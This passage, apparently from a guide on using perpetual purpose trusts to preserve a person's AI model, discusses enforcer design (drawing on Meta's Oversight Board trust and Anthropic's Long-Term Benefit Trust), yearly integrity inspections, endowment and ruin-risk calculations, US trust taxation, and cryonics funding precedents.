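Two large technology companies have used Delaware's purpose-trust statute, and both had to decide who would watch the trustees. Neither trust maintains a model.

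Facebook, now Meta, created the Oversight Board Trust in 2019 to support a panel that reviews its decisions about users' posts. It committed an initial $130 million. According to *Independence With a Purpose*, by Thomas, Duda and Maurer, the trust's stated purpose is to create, fund and oversee a structure that protects the board's operation. The trustees own a company, the company hires the board's members, and money leaves the trust only when the company's managers call for it.

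Thomas and colleagues describe a trust in which a corporate trustee and a group of individual trustees watch one another. They describe no separate enforcer. The individual trustees can remove the corporate trustee by a vote of more than two-thirds, and the corporate trustee can remove an individual if most of the other individuals agree. Facebook kept a right of consent over some decisions, including changes to how the trust invests.

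The trustees' power to remove one another works against one bad trustee, but not against a group that has become comfortable together. The individual trustees also manage the company that spends the money, so some of the people overseeing the trust are also the ones asking it for funds. Journalists and angry users also watch what the Oversight Board decides, but no journalist will be following the woman's trust.

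The Facebook trust is irrevocable, but its terms can change. Under an amendment published by the Oversight Board (2023), the settlor and any other party that contributes property state that their platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts. The words "intend to" would not suit a settlor who wants certainty.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds votes instead of money. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, are lawyers who helped draft it. The trustees must use their powers so that the company combines profit with its mission, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They rely on an agreement with the company for staff and information, and the company may refuse some requests.

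According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock-market listing, the trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors but carries no economic rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Class T is now a single share with no expiry date and that four of the five trustsees' seats were filled. The seven founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

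In the original design, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls this choice curious. Stockholders might sue disloyal trustees who harm the company, but presumably not lax trustees who permit something unsafe and profitable. The same problem applies to the woman's nephew. The company is also an awkward enforcer, because the trustees choose most of the directors who would decide whether to sue them.

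According to Morley and colleagues, the original terms also allowed amendments in three ways. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make an amendment alone, as a failsafe against the trustees.

Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, on the reading of Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Three weeks before that filing, the writer known as loops (2026) found that the company's charter contained no such override and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement (*Anthropic's corporate structure*). The agreement became public with the filing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Under the company's plan for the loss of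 the Class T stock, its directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

That kind of override makes sense for a company worth over a trillion dollars, which may need to abandon a design that turns out badly. The woman wants nearly the opposite, an arrangement in which nobody who would gain from switching off her model can outvote the person protecting it.

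### Making neglect harder

Appointing three enforcers lowers the chance that all of them neglect the job. If each has a 30% chance of neglecting it in a given year, independently of the others, all three will neglect it in about 3% of years. They won't be fully independent, because each may assume the others are checking. The trust document should therefore make one of them responsible for each year's inspection.

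The trust document should also let any one enforcer demand information and go to court alone. Under South Dakota's default rule, two idle enforcers could outvote a diligent third, and in Delaware two co-enforcers must agree. Idleness is risky in Delaware, though. According to Morris Nichols, a co-fiduciary there can still be liable for failing to take part in running a trust or to try to prevent a breach, unless the document provides otherwise.

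A simpler method is to tie pay to the yearly report. The trust document can make the enforcer's fee and part of the trust company's fee due only when the report arrives. If both do nothing, neither gets that money. The company could pay itself anyway, but that would leave a bank record that any later enforcer could use against it.

An outside auditor is worth paying for if the enforcer is a friend and not an engineer. The enforcer should choose the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the trust company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Changing auditors every five years or so would help, although few people may be able to audit an old and unusual machine.

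A numerical pass mark also makes it harder for the enforcer to ignore a problem. An enforcer who must decide whether the model "still sounds right" can put the decision off for years, but a failed test is a dated record that the model fell short. If the company has to post each result on a public web page, anyone can see when one is missing.

The friends would be the first to notice if the machine stopped running. They would notice within days and charge no fee. But some of them may prefer a newer and cleverer model, so the trust document should let them complain when the original isn't running and give them no power to approve a replacement.

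A perpetual trust will outlast its enforcers. If an enforcer serves for 12 years on average, three seats will need about 25 appointments in a century. Each enforcer could name a successor, and a law firm or a university's computing department could choose one if the enforcer doesn't. Either body may close or lose track of the arrangement, so the trust document should list several bodies that can appoint, with the court as the last resort.

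A small trust would probably get the best value from hiring one paid enforcer, whose fee depends on the report, and giving the friends standing to enforce the trust. Three enforcers and an auditor would suit a settlor with $50 million.

### A yearly inspection

The enforcer could not verify the stored copies just by asking the company for their hashes and comparing them with those in Schedule A. The company also has Schedule A and could copy the hashes from it without opening the files.

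The enforcer can prevent this trick by sending a new random number for each check. The company puts the number in front of the file and computes the hash of the two together, so nobody can work out the answer in advance. The number has to go in front because, with many common hash functions, the company could otherwise hash the file, save its progress, delete the file, and still compute the right answer when the number arrived.

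The enforcer can compare the answer with one from their own copy of the model. An enforcer without a copy can use a sealed list of questions and answers that the woman prepared while she was alive. Four hundred pairs would allow four checks a year for a century. A computer that hashes a gigabyte a second could produce all 400 pairs for a 140-gigabyte model in about 16 hours.

A right answer proves only that the company has one good copy, but the sample clause requires three. So the enforcer should visit one storage site each year, or pay someone local to do it, and run the check on the drives there.

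The next step is a restoration drill, in which a technician takes a stored copy and a blank machine and tries to get the model to produce output using only what is in the archive. The first drill will almost certainly fail because some driver or password exists only on the main machine. It is much better to discover this while that machine still works. The report should record how long the job took and what was missing.

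Neither check shows which model is answering the friends. The company knows the quarterly tests in Schedule B and could save the right answers to them, or run the original model for tests and a cheaper one the rest of the time. The enforcer needs some test questions that are kept secret from the company, and should send them through the same connection the friends use.

The woman can prepare these as well. She records the model's most likely next token at 30,000 points in various texts, which is enough for 300 points a year for a century. She gives the list to the enforcer rather than attaching it to her will, because wills generally become public at probate.

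Suppose that a faithful move to new chips changes the most likely token at 0.5% of points, while a compressed substitute changes it at 5%. In a test of 300 points, the faithful version should give one or two mismatches and the substitute about fifteen. If the test allows up to five mismatches, it would wrongly fail the faithful version or wrongly pass the substitute less than 1% of the time in each case. The real rates depend on the model, so an engineer should measure them before setting the limit.

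The enforcer may find the most problems by checking the invoices. A machine that draws 500 watts all year uses 4,380 kilowatt-hours, which costs $657 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A bill of $90 for the year means that somebody has been switching it off. The enforcer should also look for an unannounced change in the hosting contract to a smaller machine, a lapsed domain name, and payments to companies connected with the trustee.

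### Companies, user groups and AI systems

A company can probably be an enforcer in either state. Delaware's section refers to "a person", and the state's general definition of that word includes corporations, companies and associations as well as individuals. The 2025 act changed "a person who" to "a person that" in one place, which fits a company better. South Dakota's section on enforcers refers to "an enforcer" rather than "a person". An enforcer there must be able to owe a duty, receive pay and petition a court, and a company can do all three.

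A company is an attractive enforcer for a trust meant to last for centuries because it doesn't die, but its ownership can change. The model's host should not be the enforcer, since it would be inspecting its own work. The developer is also a poor choice if it wants to move everyone to a newer product.

A group of users might also serve as enforcer, since its members would care about the result. An informal online group is risky because its members may disagree about who speaks for it, and the trust company would raise this in court. It is safer for the users to form a small non-profit company and have the trust document appoint that company. This also works for people who use the same public model and want to share the cost of one competent enforcer among dozens of trusts.

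An AI system cannot serve as enforcer under present law. It is not a person as Delaware defines the term, and it cannot accept an appointment or submit to a court's jurisdiction. South Dakota's wording leaves slightly more room for argument, but a fiduciary that owns nothing could not pay damages for a breach, and a court could easily find it "unfit". The enforcers of a STAR trust must also be persons.

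An enforcer could still use AI as a tool. A monitoring system could check the hashes every night, send the secret questions, read each invoice and draft the petition for a human or a company to sign. It would be cheap, and its checks wouldn't become less careful over the decades. The woman's own model should not do this job, because if it were damaged, it couldn't be trusted to detect the damage.

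The monitor should run on the enforcer's computer, with the trust reimbursing the enforcer for the cost. If the trust company ran it, the company could shut down the monitor along with the model. Because the company could still shut down the model, the monitor should send an alert when a report fails to arrive as well as when one looks wrong. The alerts should also go to the friends and the body that appoints successors, in case the enforcer has stopped reading them.

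## How large the fund must be

The enforcer, the auditor, the monitoring computer and the things they inspect all cost money. A trust can run out of money even if no legal rule will ever end it. The woman therefore has to work out how much her instructions will cost each year and how much capital will cover that cost permanently.

### Three yearly budgets

The table gives round estimates at late-2026 prices. A settlor should replace these estimates with real quotes. The storage budget covers keeping copies of a 140-gigabyte model in three places. The small model runs on one processor in a locked room. The large one has several hundred billion weights and needs a server with eight processors in a commercial data centre.

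| Yearly cost | Store the weights | Run a small model | Run a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing drives and computers | $200 | $1,500 | $80,000 |
| Electricity, space and connection | $100 | $1,300 | $30,000 |
| Engineer, including tests and security patches | $1,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Trustee | $5,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Enforcer | $1,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Tax return, insurance and audit | $1,200 | $2,200 | $10,000 |
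| **Total** | **$8,500** | **$20,000** | **$220,000** |

The small model's computer costs $7,500 and lasts five years. Its electricity costs about $657 a year, the same figure as in the enforcer's invoice check. The engineer charges $1,000 a day and works six days a year, four on the quarterly tests and patches and two on repairs. A machine that is never connected to the internet needs fewer patches, but the woman's friends have to travel to use it.

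The large model's server costs $400,000 and also lasts five years. At 10 kilowatts it uses about $13,000 of electricity a year, and the rest of the $30,000 pays the data centre for cooling, space and a connection.

Most of the settlor's money pays for people's time. Hardware is the largest item only for the large model, where it is slightly more than a third of the total. In the small case, people and paperwork account for 86% of the budget. In the storage case, the trustee's fee alone is more than half, and the drives cost very little.

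### The endowment formula

Let *C* be the first year's cost, *r* the yearly return after inflation, tax and fees, and *d* the fraction by which the cost falls each year. The trustee pays *C* at the end of the first year, *C*(1 − *d*) at the end of the second, and so on. Money that the trustee needs a year later can earn interest for a year longer, so each payment takes (1 − *d*)/(1 + *r*) times as much capital today as the one before. Adding up the endless series gives the fund:

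*F* = *C* / (*r* + *d*)

In the small model, with *C* at $20,000 and *r* at 2%, the fund must be $1,000,000 if costs never fall. If costs fall 20% a year forever, about $91,000 is enough. If they fall 20% a year for ten years and then level off, the fund must be about $171,000.

A settlor should be suspicious of the lower estimates. After ten such falls, the whole budget would be about $2,150 a year, roughly a third of the trustee's present fee. The cost of chips may fall that far, but the cost of trust officers' work probably won't. Reading a report and signing a cheque takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, but wages for such work still rise because employers have to match what workers could earn elsewhere. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

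It is better to budget for computing and people separately. The small model's hardware, electricity and space cost $2,800 a year. If that cost falls 20% a year for ever, a fund of about $13,000 will cover it. Paying people takes the other $17,200 a year, which requires $860,000 at constant prices. The falling cost of computing would therefore reduce the million-dollar fund by only about an eighth.

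If those wages and fees rise 1% a year faster than inflation, the return on that part of the fund effectively falls from 2% to 1%, and that part must double to $1,720,000. The woman's $2 million still covers this, with little to spare. If wages rise as fast as the fund grows, no sum is large enough.

The fund could be smaller if AI takes over the engineer's work. If the price of that work then falls as chip prices have, and other fees stay constant, the required fund drops to $600,000. Nearly all of that pays for the trustee, the enforcer and the accountant, whom the law or the trust document would still require.

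The split matters more for the large model. It needs a fund of $11 million at constant prices, but $6 million is enough if its hardware and data-centre costs fall 20% a year.

At 2%, the settlor's $200,000 fund produces $4,000 a year, which does not cover even the $5,000 trustee fee for storage. If he spends $8,500 a year, the money lasts about 32 years. South Dakota law would allow his trust to run forever, but he can't afford that unless he finds a cheaper trustee or shares one with other people.

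### How fast do costs fall?

The best evidence for a high *d* comes from processors. The research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the calculations per second that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. The price of a given amount of arithmetic therefore fell about 24% a year. A preserved model benefits from this trend because it stays the same size while the chips improve.

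However, a trust has to buy a whole computer, not units of computing power, and the cheapest suitable computer may be faster in ten years but cost about the same. Drives may likewise get bigger without getting cheaper, which saves the trustee nothing because a 140-gigabyte file already fits many times over on an ordinary drive. For the storage budget, *d* is probably close to zero.

Language models also need a great deal of memory to hold their weights, and memory does not always get cheaper. In 2026 AI data centres bought so much of it that ordinary computers became more expensive. One such year hardly changes the average cost over a century, but a trust with a tight budget could struggle to replace a computer that failed that year. This is a reason to keep a spare machine and some cash.

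Storage costs may not keep falling as quickly as they have in the past. The cost of digital storage had dropped exponentially for thirty years, a pattern known as Kryder's Law, when *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) examined what would happen if the decline slowed or stopped. It also pointed out that digital files need continual funding, whereas paper survives neglect well. Floods in Thailand had closed disk factories in 2011 and raised prices, and in the following years prices fell much more slowly than before.

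The formula shows why archivists were worried. With *r* at 2%, cutting *d* from 40% to 20% raises the fund from 2.4 to 4.5 years' costs, which a cautious planner could absorb. Cutting *d* from 10% to zero raises it from 8.3 to 50 years' costs. An error of a few percentage points in *d* therefore makes little difference when prices are falling fast, but can leave the fund far too small when they are nearly flat.

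*Toward an Economic Model of Long-Term Storage* reports a similar effect from a simulation that estimated the endowment needed for a 98% chance of lasting a hundred years. In the simulation, each drive costs $150, lasts seven years and needs an hour of labour a year at $50 an hour. That comes to about $21 a year for the drive, under $6 for electricity and $50 for labour. Labour was the largest of these costs even in an archive that started with 100 terabytes, and the woman's trust has far less data over which to spread it.

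### Paying once for storage

Some institutions have tried to sell permanent storage for a single payment. Serge Goldstein presented Princeton's service, Pay Once, Store Endlessly, at a meeting in 2010, according to David Rosenthal, the chief scientist of a digital-preservation programme at Stanford. If the price of storage halves each time the disks need replacing, the total cost is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds twice the cost of the first disks. An archive could then charge double and store the data for ever, without earning any interest.

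Princeton charged about $3,000 a terabyte when a shop sold bare disks for about $50, so it evidently allowed for much more than disks. Rosenthal thought the service raised questions that needed a more sophisticated model, such as how an archive's own machines compare with rented cloud storage. Archives still had reasons to like the idea. King writes in *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model* that one payment fits neatly into a digitisation project's budget and adds nothing to the archive's yearly running costs.

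The non-profit Permanent.org sells a version to the public. *How our endowment works* describes investing a fee of about $10 per gigabyte and using the returns to pay for storage. If a cloud company charges two cents per gigabyte per month, or 24 cents a year, the $10 must earn 2.4% a year after inflation if storage prices never fall, which makes the plan fairly conservative. At the same rate, the woman would pay a one-time fee of $1,400 for her 140 gigabytes.

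Her own trust would need $425,000 to pay for storage at $8,500 a year. Permanent.org can charge much less because thousands of customers share its staff and because, as a non-profit, it pays no tax on its investments. But a customer has only a contract with a charity, and no enforcer visits the drives. That may still be a good bargain for the man with $200,000 and a public model. He could buy storage from two or three such services and keep the rest of his money for occasional sessions with the model.

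Arweave replaces the charity with a network of computers whose owners earn cryptocurrency for storing files. The user pays once, and most of the payment goes into an endowment that pays the owners over time. Chainscore Labs, a company that builds blockchain software, says the endowment is based on the assumption that storage costs fall only 0.5% a year, compared with about 30% historically. It puts the price of storing a gigabyte for 200 years at about $1.

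Each of the two numbers in that plan implies the other. With no interest and *d* at 0.5%, the formula gives *F* = *C*/0.005, or 200 times the first year's cost. A fund that would cover 200 years at today's price will therefore last forever if the price falls by 0.5% a year.

That is a much safer assumption about disks than Princeton's, but Arweave holds its endowment in its own cryptocurrency, so the fund could lose most of its value even while storage kept getting cheaper. Anyone can also read what a user puts there, so the woman would have to encrypt her memory files and rely on the encryption staying unbroken for the next few centuries. She could sensibly use Arweave for one extra copy of a public model. Neither service would run the model or test whether it still works.

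### When the bad years come first

The endowment formula assumes the same return every year, but actual returns vary. Suppose a trust starts with $400,000 and spends $20,000 at the end of each year. If it earns 11% a year after inflation for ten years and then loses 3% a year for ten, it finishes with about $416,000. If the ten bad years come first, it finishes with about $6,000 and runs out the next year.

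If neither trust spent anything, both would end with the same sum. With spending, the trust whose bad years come first sells a large part of its investments while prices are low, so it has little left to grow in the good years.

An adviser who quotes only an average return will miss this. A standard result in actuarial mathematics gives the chance that a fund with fluctuating returns eventually runs out. Suppose that the fund's growth after inflation typically compounds at 2% a year, that yearly returns scatter around this with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that one year's return does not affect the next. If *x* is 200 times the share of the fund spent in the first year, the chance of ruin is

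1 − e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6)

For the small model at a constant $20,000 a year, it gives the following figures.

| Fund | Share spent in the first year | Chance of eventually running out |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 2.0% | 57% |
| $1,500,000 | 1.3% | 28% |
| $2,000,000 | 1.0% | 14% |
| $3,000,000 | 0.7% | 5% |
| $4,000,000 | 0.5% | 2% |

The $1 million fund that seemed exactly enough is more likely than not to run out, and the woman's $2 million fund has about a one in seven chance of failing. These figures depend on the assumed returns, and real markets have worse crashes than this model allows, so the second digit is unreliable. It still seems safe to say that a fund that must last for ever needs to be a good deal larger than *C*/(*r* + *d*). But a settlor who makes the fund too large runs a legal risk, since some courts can reduce a fund that they think is too big for its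 purpose.

### Pausing the model

She can also reduce the risk by letting spending fall with the fund's value. A trust that spends exactly 1% of its current value each year never reaches zero, because it always keeps the other 99%. But the electricity bill doesn't fall when the fund does. If the woman's fund shrinks to $1 million, 1% of it is $10,000, which pays for storage but not for running the model.

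A shortage of money does much less harm to a language model than to a dog. The trustee can switch the model off, keep the weights and restart it years later with nothing lost, provided that somebody has kept the rest of the archive usable. Paragraph 6 of the sample clause puts storage ahead of tests and conversation if money runs short. It also needs to state how low the fund can fall before that priority applies, so that the trustee doesn't wait until the fund is nearly empty.

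Suppose that the trustee must pause the model if the fund ever falls to $1 million, which is fifty years of full spending. On the assumptions behind the table, there is about a one in four chance that this happens. If it does and the trustee carries on as before, the fund then has a 57% chance of running out. If the trustee instead stores the weights for $8,500 a year, the chance is 9%. Over the whole life of the trust, a permanent pause at that point cuts the risk of losing everything from about 14% to about 2%. Doubling the fund to $4 million would reduce the risk by the same amount.

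Most settlors would want the model to start again when the fund recovers, perhaps at $1.5 million, and would accept somewhat more risk in return. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the trustee from switching the model on and off every time the stock market moves.

During a pause the trustee can rent a machine for the quarterly tests, which take only a few hours each, even for the large model. If a cloud company charges $4 an hour for each processor, four sessions of four hours on eight processors cost about $500 a year, compared with $110,000 for the trust's own server and data-centre space. The cloud company's staff might be able to copy a private model, so a settlor who cares about secrecy should pay more for a machine that the trustee controls.

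This comparison also suggests that, unless somebody talks to the model most days, a trust can save money from the start by renting a computer only when one of the friends asks for a conversation. A large model may then cost little more than a small one.

### How the United States taxes the income

All these calculations use the return after tax. An ordinary trust can deduct the income it distributes to a beneficiary, who then pays the tax, often at a lower rate. A purpose trust, such as one for a dog, has no beneficiary who can pay the tax. The Ohio court that upheld the money for Trixie ruled that no inheritance tax was due on it because it passed to an animal, not a person. *Max's Taxes* (Beyer and Wilkerson, 2009) describes how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) stopped such trusts from avoiding income tax in a similar way.

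In Revenue Ruling 76-486 (1976), the IRS considered a pet trust that was valid under a state statute. It decided that the trust must pay tax on its income and cannot deduct what it spends on the pet as a distribution, and that nobody else owes tax on those amounts as a beneficiary. The same reasoning should cover the woman's trust, because a model, like a pet, is not a person.

The tax rate is less certain. The IRS applied section 1(d) of the tax code, which at the time contained the rates for both trusts and married people who file separately. In 1977 Congress moved trusts to a new section with less generous brackets. Beyer and Wilkerson think pet trusts are most likely now taxed under that section too, and Simmons reports that most commentators agree.

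The fund's income tax depends heavily on which rate schedule applies. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025), a trust pays the top rate of 37% on income above $16,000 in 2026, while a married person filing separately pays it only on income above $384,350. On $50,000 of interest, the tax is $16,431 at the trust rates and $5,752 at the separate-filer rates. A settlor should budget for the higher figure. The thresholds rise with inflation, and the IRS (2026) announced the 2027 schedules on 5 November.

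A second tax applies to investment income. The IRS's *1041-ES Estimated Tax for Estates and Trusts* gives its rate as 3.8% and, for most trusts, the same $16,000 threshold. The woman's trust therefore pays the federal government 40.8 cents of each additional dollar of interest.

### Can the trust deduct its running costs?

If the woman's trust could deduct the cost of running the model from its income, most of this problem would go away. The nearest precedent is a trust left by Alfred I. duPont, which had to maintain Nemours, the 300-acre Delaware estate where his widow lived, with its mansion, formal gardens and man-made lakes. In 1966 and 1967 the trust spent more than $250,000 a year on general upkeep, plus about $114,000 on projects such as repaving the roads and restoring a classical temple, and it tried to deduct all of it.

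The trust lost in the Fifth Circuit's *Alfred I. Dupont Testamentary Trust v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1975). The trustees argued that upkeep was one of their fundamental duties. The court answered that Nemours was still not property held to produce income, and that the trustees had to perform their duties "at the expense of the trust, rather than the public fisc". The widow's rent of $1 a year did not make the estate rental property either, so the woman can't solve her problem by charging each friend a dollar.

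The trustees then argued that the upkeep was a distribution to the widow. The U.S. Tax Court rejected this too in *Alfred I. Dupont Testamentary Trust v. Comm* (1976), because her right to the upkeep came from an old lease and not from her position as a beneficiary. A trust can deduct a distribution only if the recipient takes it as a beneficiary. The Delaware rule that stops a hosting company from becoming a beneficiary therefore makes it very hard to treat the company's fee as a distribution.

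Simmons is more hopeful that some expenses are deductible. He compares a trust that supports two children from a leased farm with an identical trust that also aims to preserve the farm, and asks why the second trust should lose its maintenance deductions because of the added purpose. He suggests that a deductible expense either preserves value inside the trust or becomes taxable income for the recipient. An engineer's fee would qualify because it is taxable income for the engineer. On his reasoning, a pet trust might deduct ordinary dog food but not steak and lobster.

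Unlike the farm, which earns rent, the model earns nothing. The gardeners at Nemours presumably paid tax on their wages too, and the trust still lost its deduction. Unless the model has paying customers and a real prospect of profit, the woman should assume that the costs of electricity, hardware and engineers are not deductible. The trustee's fee and the cost of the tax return are much safer to deduct, because they arise only because of the trust. Together they total less than $8,200 in the small case, and deducting them would save at most about $3,300 a year.

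Beyer and Wilkerson describe another way to reduce the tax on a trust for a pet. The owner makes the caregiver the beneficiary, on condition that the caregiver looks after the animal. The trust then deducts what it pays the caregiver, who is taxed on that money at an individual's rates. In their example of a $1 million trust that earned $50,000, this reduced the total tax at 2008 rates from $16,519 to $14,000.

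The woman could do the same with an engineer. She would save some tax, but the saving doesn't look large enough to justify giving the engineer a beneficiary's rights to information and to sue, which her lawyer has worked hard to keep from suppliers.

### The million-dollar fund after tax

The small model needed $1 million at a 2% return. If that fund earns 4.5% before inflation of 2.5%, entirely from taxable bonds, and deducts nothing, it receives $45,000 in interest and owes $15,683 in the two federal taxes. The trustee must put $25,000 back into the fund to keep up with inflation. That leaves $4,317 toward the model's annual cost of $20,000.

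Inflation causes much of the shortfall. More than half of the interest only replaces lost buying power, but the IRS taxes all of it as income. Even with perfectly steady returns, this fund would run out in about sixty years.

The trustee can do far better by choosing different investments. Beyer and Wilkerson suggest municipal bonds, whose interest is free of federal income tax, or shares chosen for growth. A trust owes no tax on a share's growth until it sells the share, and the top federal rate on long-term gains is 20% plus the 3.8% net investment income tax. The next table compares the funds needed to spend $20,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, forever.

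| Investment | Fund needed |
|---|---|
| No tax, 4.5% return | $1.0 million |
| Shares: 1.5% in dividends and 3% in growth, sold only to pay bills | $1.2 million |
| Municipal bonds paying 3.5% | $2.0 million |
| Taxable bonds paying 4.5% | $10.6 million |

The figure for shares assumes that everything the trustee sells is taxable gain, which will be nearly true after several decades. Shares require the smallest fund of the taxed options, but they also have the largest losses in bad years, so the trust needs a larger reserve to avoid running out of money. A trustee who treats a perpetual trust like a savings account will probably exhaust it. A mixture of shares and municipal bonds seems sensible for most funds.

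### State tax

In the taxable-bond example, a 5% state income tax would take $2,250, more than half of what was left for the model. South Dakota has no income tax. Delaware has one, but Northern Trust explains that a trust can deduct income it accumulates for beneficiaries who live outside the state. A pure purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so it is unclear whether the deduction applies. The woman's lawyer should resolve this before she funds the trust.

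Other states may tax the trust as well. New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania, among others, treat a trust as a resident if the settlor lived there when it became irrevocable, although trustees have won several cases against such taxes. Northern Trust warns that California may tax a Delaware trust that has an investment or distribution adviser in California, where many of the engineers who could direct the care of a language model live. A settlor who appoints one of them as an adviser could expose the whole fund to some of the highest state tax rates in the country, so she may prefer to hire the engineer as a contractor with no power over the trustee.

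### Estate and generation-skipping tax

Most software owners' estates won't owe federal estate tax. The exclusion is $15 million for people who die in 2026 and $15,480,000 for those who die in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Releases 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026). If the woman with $2 million owns little else, her estate will owe nothing.

If the woman with $50 million dies in 2027 and has made no large gifts, her estate owes 40% of the amount above the exemption, or about $13.8 million, which leaves a fund of $36.2 million. That is still ample, because the large model's $220,000 budget is 0.6% of it. She can't reduce the tax by leaving whatever remains to a charity. Beyer and Wilkerson report that in Revenue Ruling 78-105 the IRS refused a charitable deduction for a pet trust even where a charity would receive the money after the pet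 died.

The generation-skipping tax applies when wealth passes to grandchildren or to people of their generation, and it too has a $15 million exemption in 2026. It can also apply to a purpose trust, even though no generation receives anything, because the tax code covers trusts in which nobody holds an interest. The code treats such a trust as if it were a grandchild unless some of the money could one day go to a person in a nearer generation.

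If the woman leaves any surplus only to her nephew's grandchildren, her estate could owe this tax as soon as she dies. Naming the nephew as a possible recipient too should avoid that, though tax may be due later if the surplus goes to his descendants. Either way, her executor should allocate some of her exemption to the trust. The exemption is large enough to cover all of a $2 million trust.

### Foreign trusts

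Inflation and US income tax both erode the fund. A Cayman or Jersey trust pays no local income tax on foreign investments, but if an American creates a foreign trust that could benefit anyone in the United States, she pays US tax on its income during her lifetime as if she still owned the property. Friends in Ohio who may use the model free of charge could well count as people who benefit.

If the trust has no American beneficiary, the settlor generally owes tax when she transfers investments that have risen in value, as though she had sold them. After that, a foreign trust usually pays no American tax on bank interest or on gains from shares, though it may lose 30% of its American dividends to tax. Its fund could therefore be close to the $1 million needed without tax, plus enough to cover the Cayman trustee's charges. The settlor must also report the transfer, and the penalty for not doing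 so can reach 35% of the property, or $700,000 on a gift of $2 million.

An American trust can also become foreign for tax purposes by accident. It is American only if a court in the United States can supervise it and Americans control all its substantial decisions. If the woman's trustee is in Delaware but she gives her engineer in Berlin a veto over the trust's investments, the trust may be foreign and subject to the reporting rules for foreign trusts. She can avoid this by letting him advise and inspect while an American makes the decisions.

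The same care applies to the power to move the trust abroad if a legislature threatens it. When an American trust becomes foreign, the law generally treats it as having sold everything it owns. A fund that has held shares for fifty years could owe nearly a quarter of its value in tax, so the trustee should try moving the trust to another American state first.

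## What cryonics trusts show

Nobody has yet kept an AI model running for decades on an invested fund, so any budget for one is partly guesswork. Cryonics organisations have used such funds to keep human bodies frozen since the last century. They preserve people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, no complex organism has ever been revived after the full procedure.

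A person who wants cryonic preservation needs someone to keep buying liquid nitrogen until revival becomes possible, and a storage fund pays for this. The person may also want a revival trust, which keeps money for them to live on afterwards. The storage fund is much closer to what the woman needs for her servers.

### When relatives paid for storage

In the early days of cryonics, living relatives paid for storage in instalments. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation (Alcor) of Scottsdale, Arizona, says that this "simply did not work". Relatives stopped paying and bodies thawed, though never at Alcor. Some families did keep up the storage. James Bedford was frozen in January 1967, and Alcor records that it received him from his son Norman in September 1987. But a plan that may need centuries can't depend on a willing relative in every generation.

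The pioneers also greatly underestimated the price. Robert Ettinger, whose book launched the movement, wrote in 1965 that preparation and perpetual storage would cost less than $8,500. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* (2011), a paper by its managers and directors, put the minimum for a whole body at $200,000. Inflation would have raised Ettinger's figure to only about $61,000 by 2011.

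Alcor now requires the full amount soon after death. *Rest in Freeze* (Mohammed, 2024) reports that about 90% of Alcor's members provide it through life insurance. Insurance might also help the settlor who has $200,000. He could name his trustee to receive the payout from a policy worth more than his savings.

Insurance doesn't solve the problem of inflation, though. Alcor used to let members keep the funding they arranged when they joined, even after it raised its minimums. By August 2011, 641 of its 944 members had arranged too little, by a total of $32.6 million. A settlor who leaves a fixed sum in her will can face the same problem. If she signs at 50 and dies at 85, and inflation averages 3%, a legacy of $2 million will buy only what about $710,000 bought when she signed. Her will should raise the sum with inflation or define it as a multiple of the model's yearly cost.

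### The Alcor Patient Care Trusts

Alcor first kept its storage money in an internal account. By late 1991 the account held nearly $1 million, and the directors worried that someone suing Alcor could reach it, or that Alcor might spend it in a bad year. They wanted a separate trust, but the people in storage, whom Alcor calls patients, are legally dead and cannot be beneficiaries. Setting up the Alcor Patient Care Trust took almost eight years, and it became irrevocable in 1999.

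In the trust agreement, Alcor (1997) named itself as the beneficiary, acting for the patients. It called them "long-term research specimens" and gave the trust's purpose as scientific research and education. The trust therefore isn't a non-charitable purpose trust. It shares Alcor's exemption from income tax, which is valuable to a fund that must last. An archive that kept historic AI models for researchers might get the same exemption, but a trust for one woman's AI companion probably wouldn't.

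Alcor created a companion organization in 2016, the Alcor Care Trust, which has its own tax exemption and has held most of the investments since 2018. The older trust still pays the bills and owns nearly all of the company that owns Alcor's building.

Each trust has five unpaid trustees, who must all be Alcor members and so expect to be stored there themselves. At least three of the older trust's trustees should also be relatives or partners of people already in storage. These trustees can reject individual items on Alcor's bills, and an arbitrator settles any dispute.

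This seems to address the problem of enforcers who don't act better than anything in the purpose-trust statutes. A trustee who lets the fund run down endangers a dead husband or wife, and later himself. Alcor still has considerable power, because it sends the bills, elects the older trust's trustees and is the only beneficiary with a right to enforce that trust. Three of the Care Trust's five trustees must be Alcor directors.

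At the end of 2024 the Care Trust held $30.4 million, up from $17.4 million two years earlier, according to its tax return, republished by the filings site Siviq. Alcor estimated that it needed $22.7 million to keep its existing patients in storage indefinitely. Published patient counts range from about 230, in Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024), to 252, in a forum post called *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival*. The fund therefore has roughly $120,000 to $130,000 per patient.

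### Living on 2% a year

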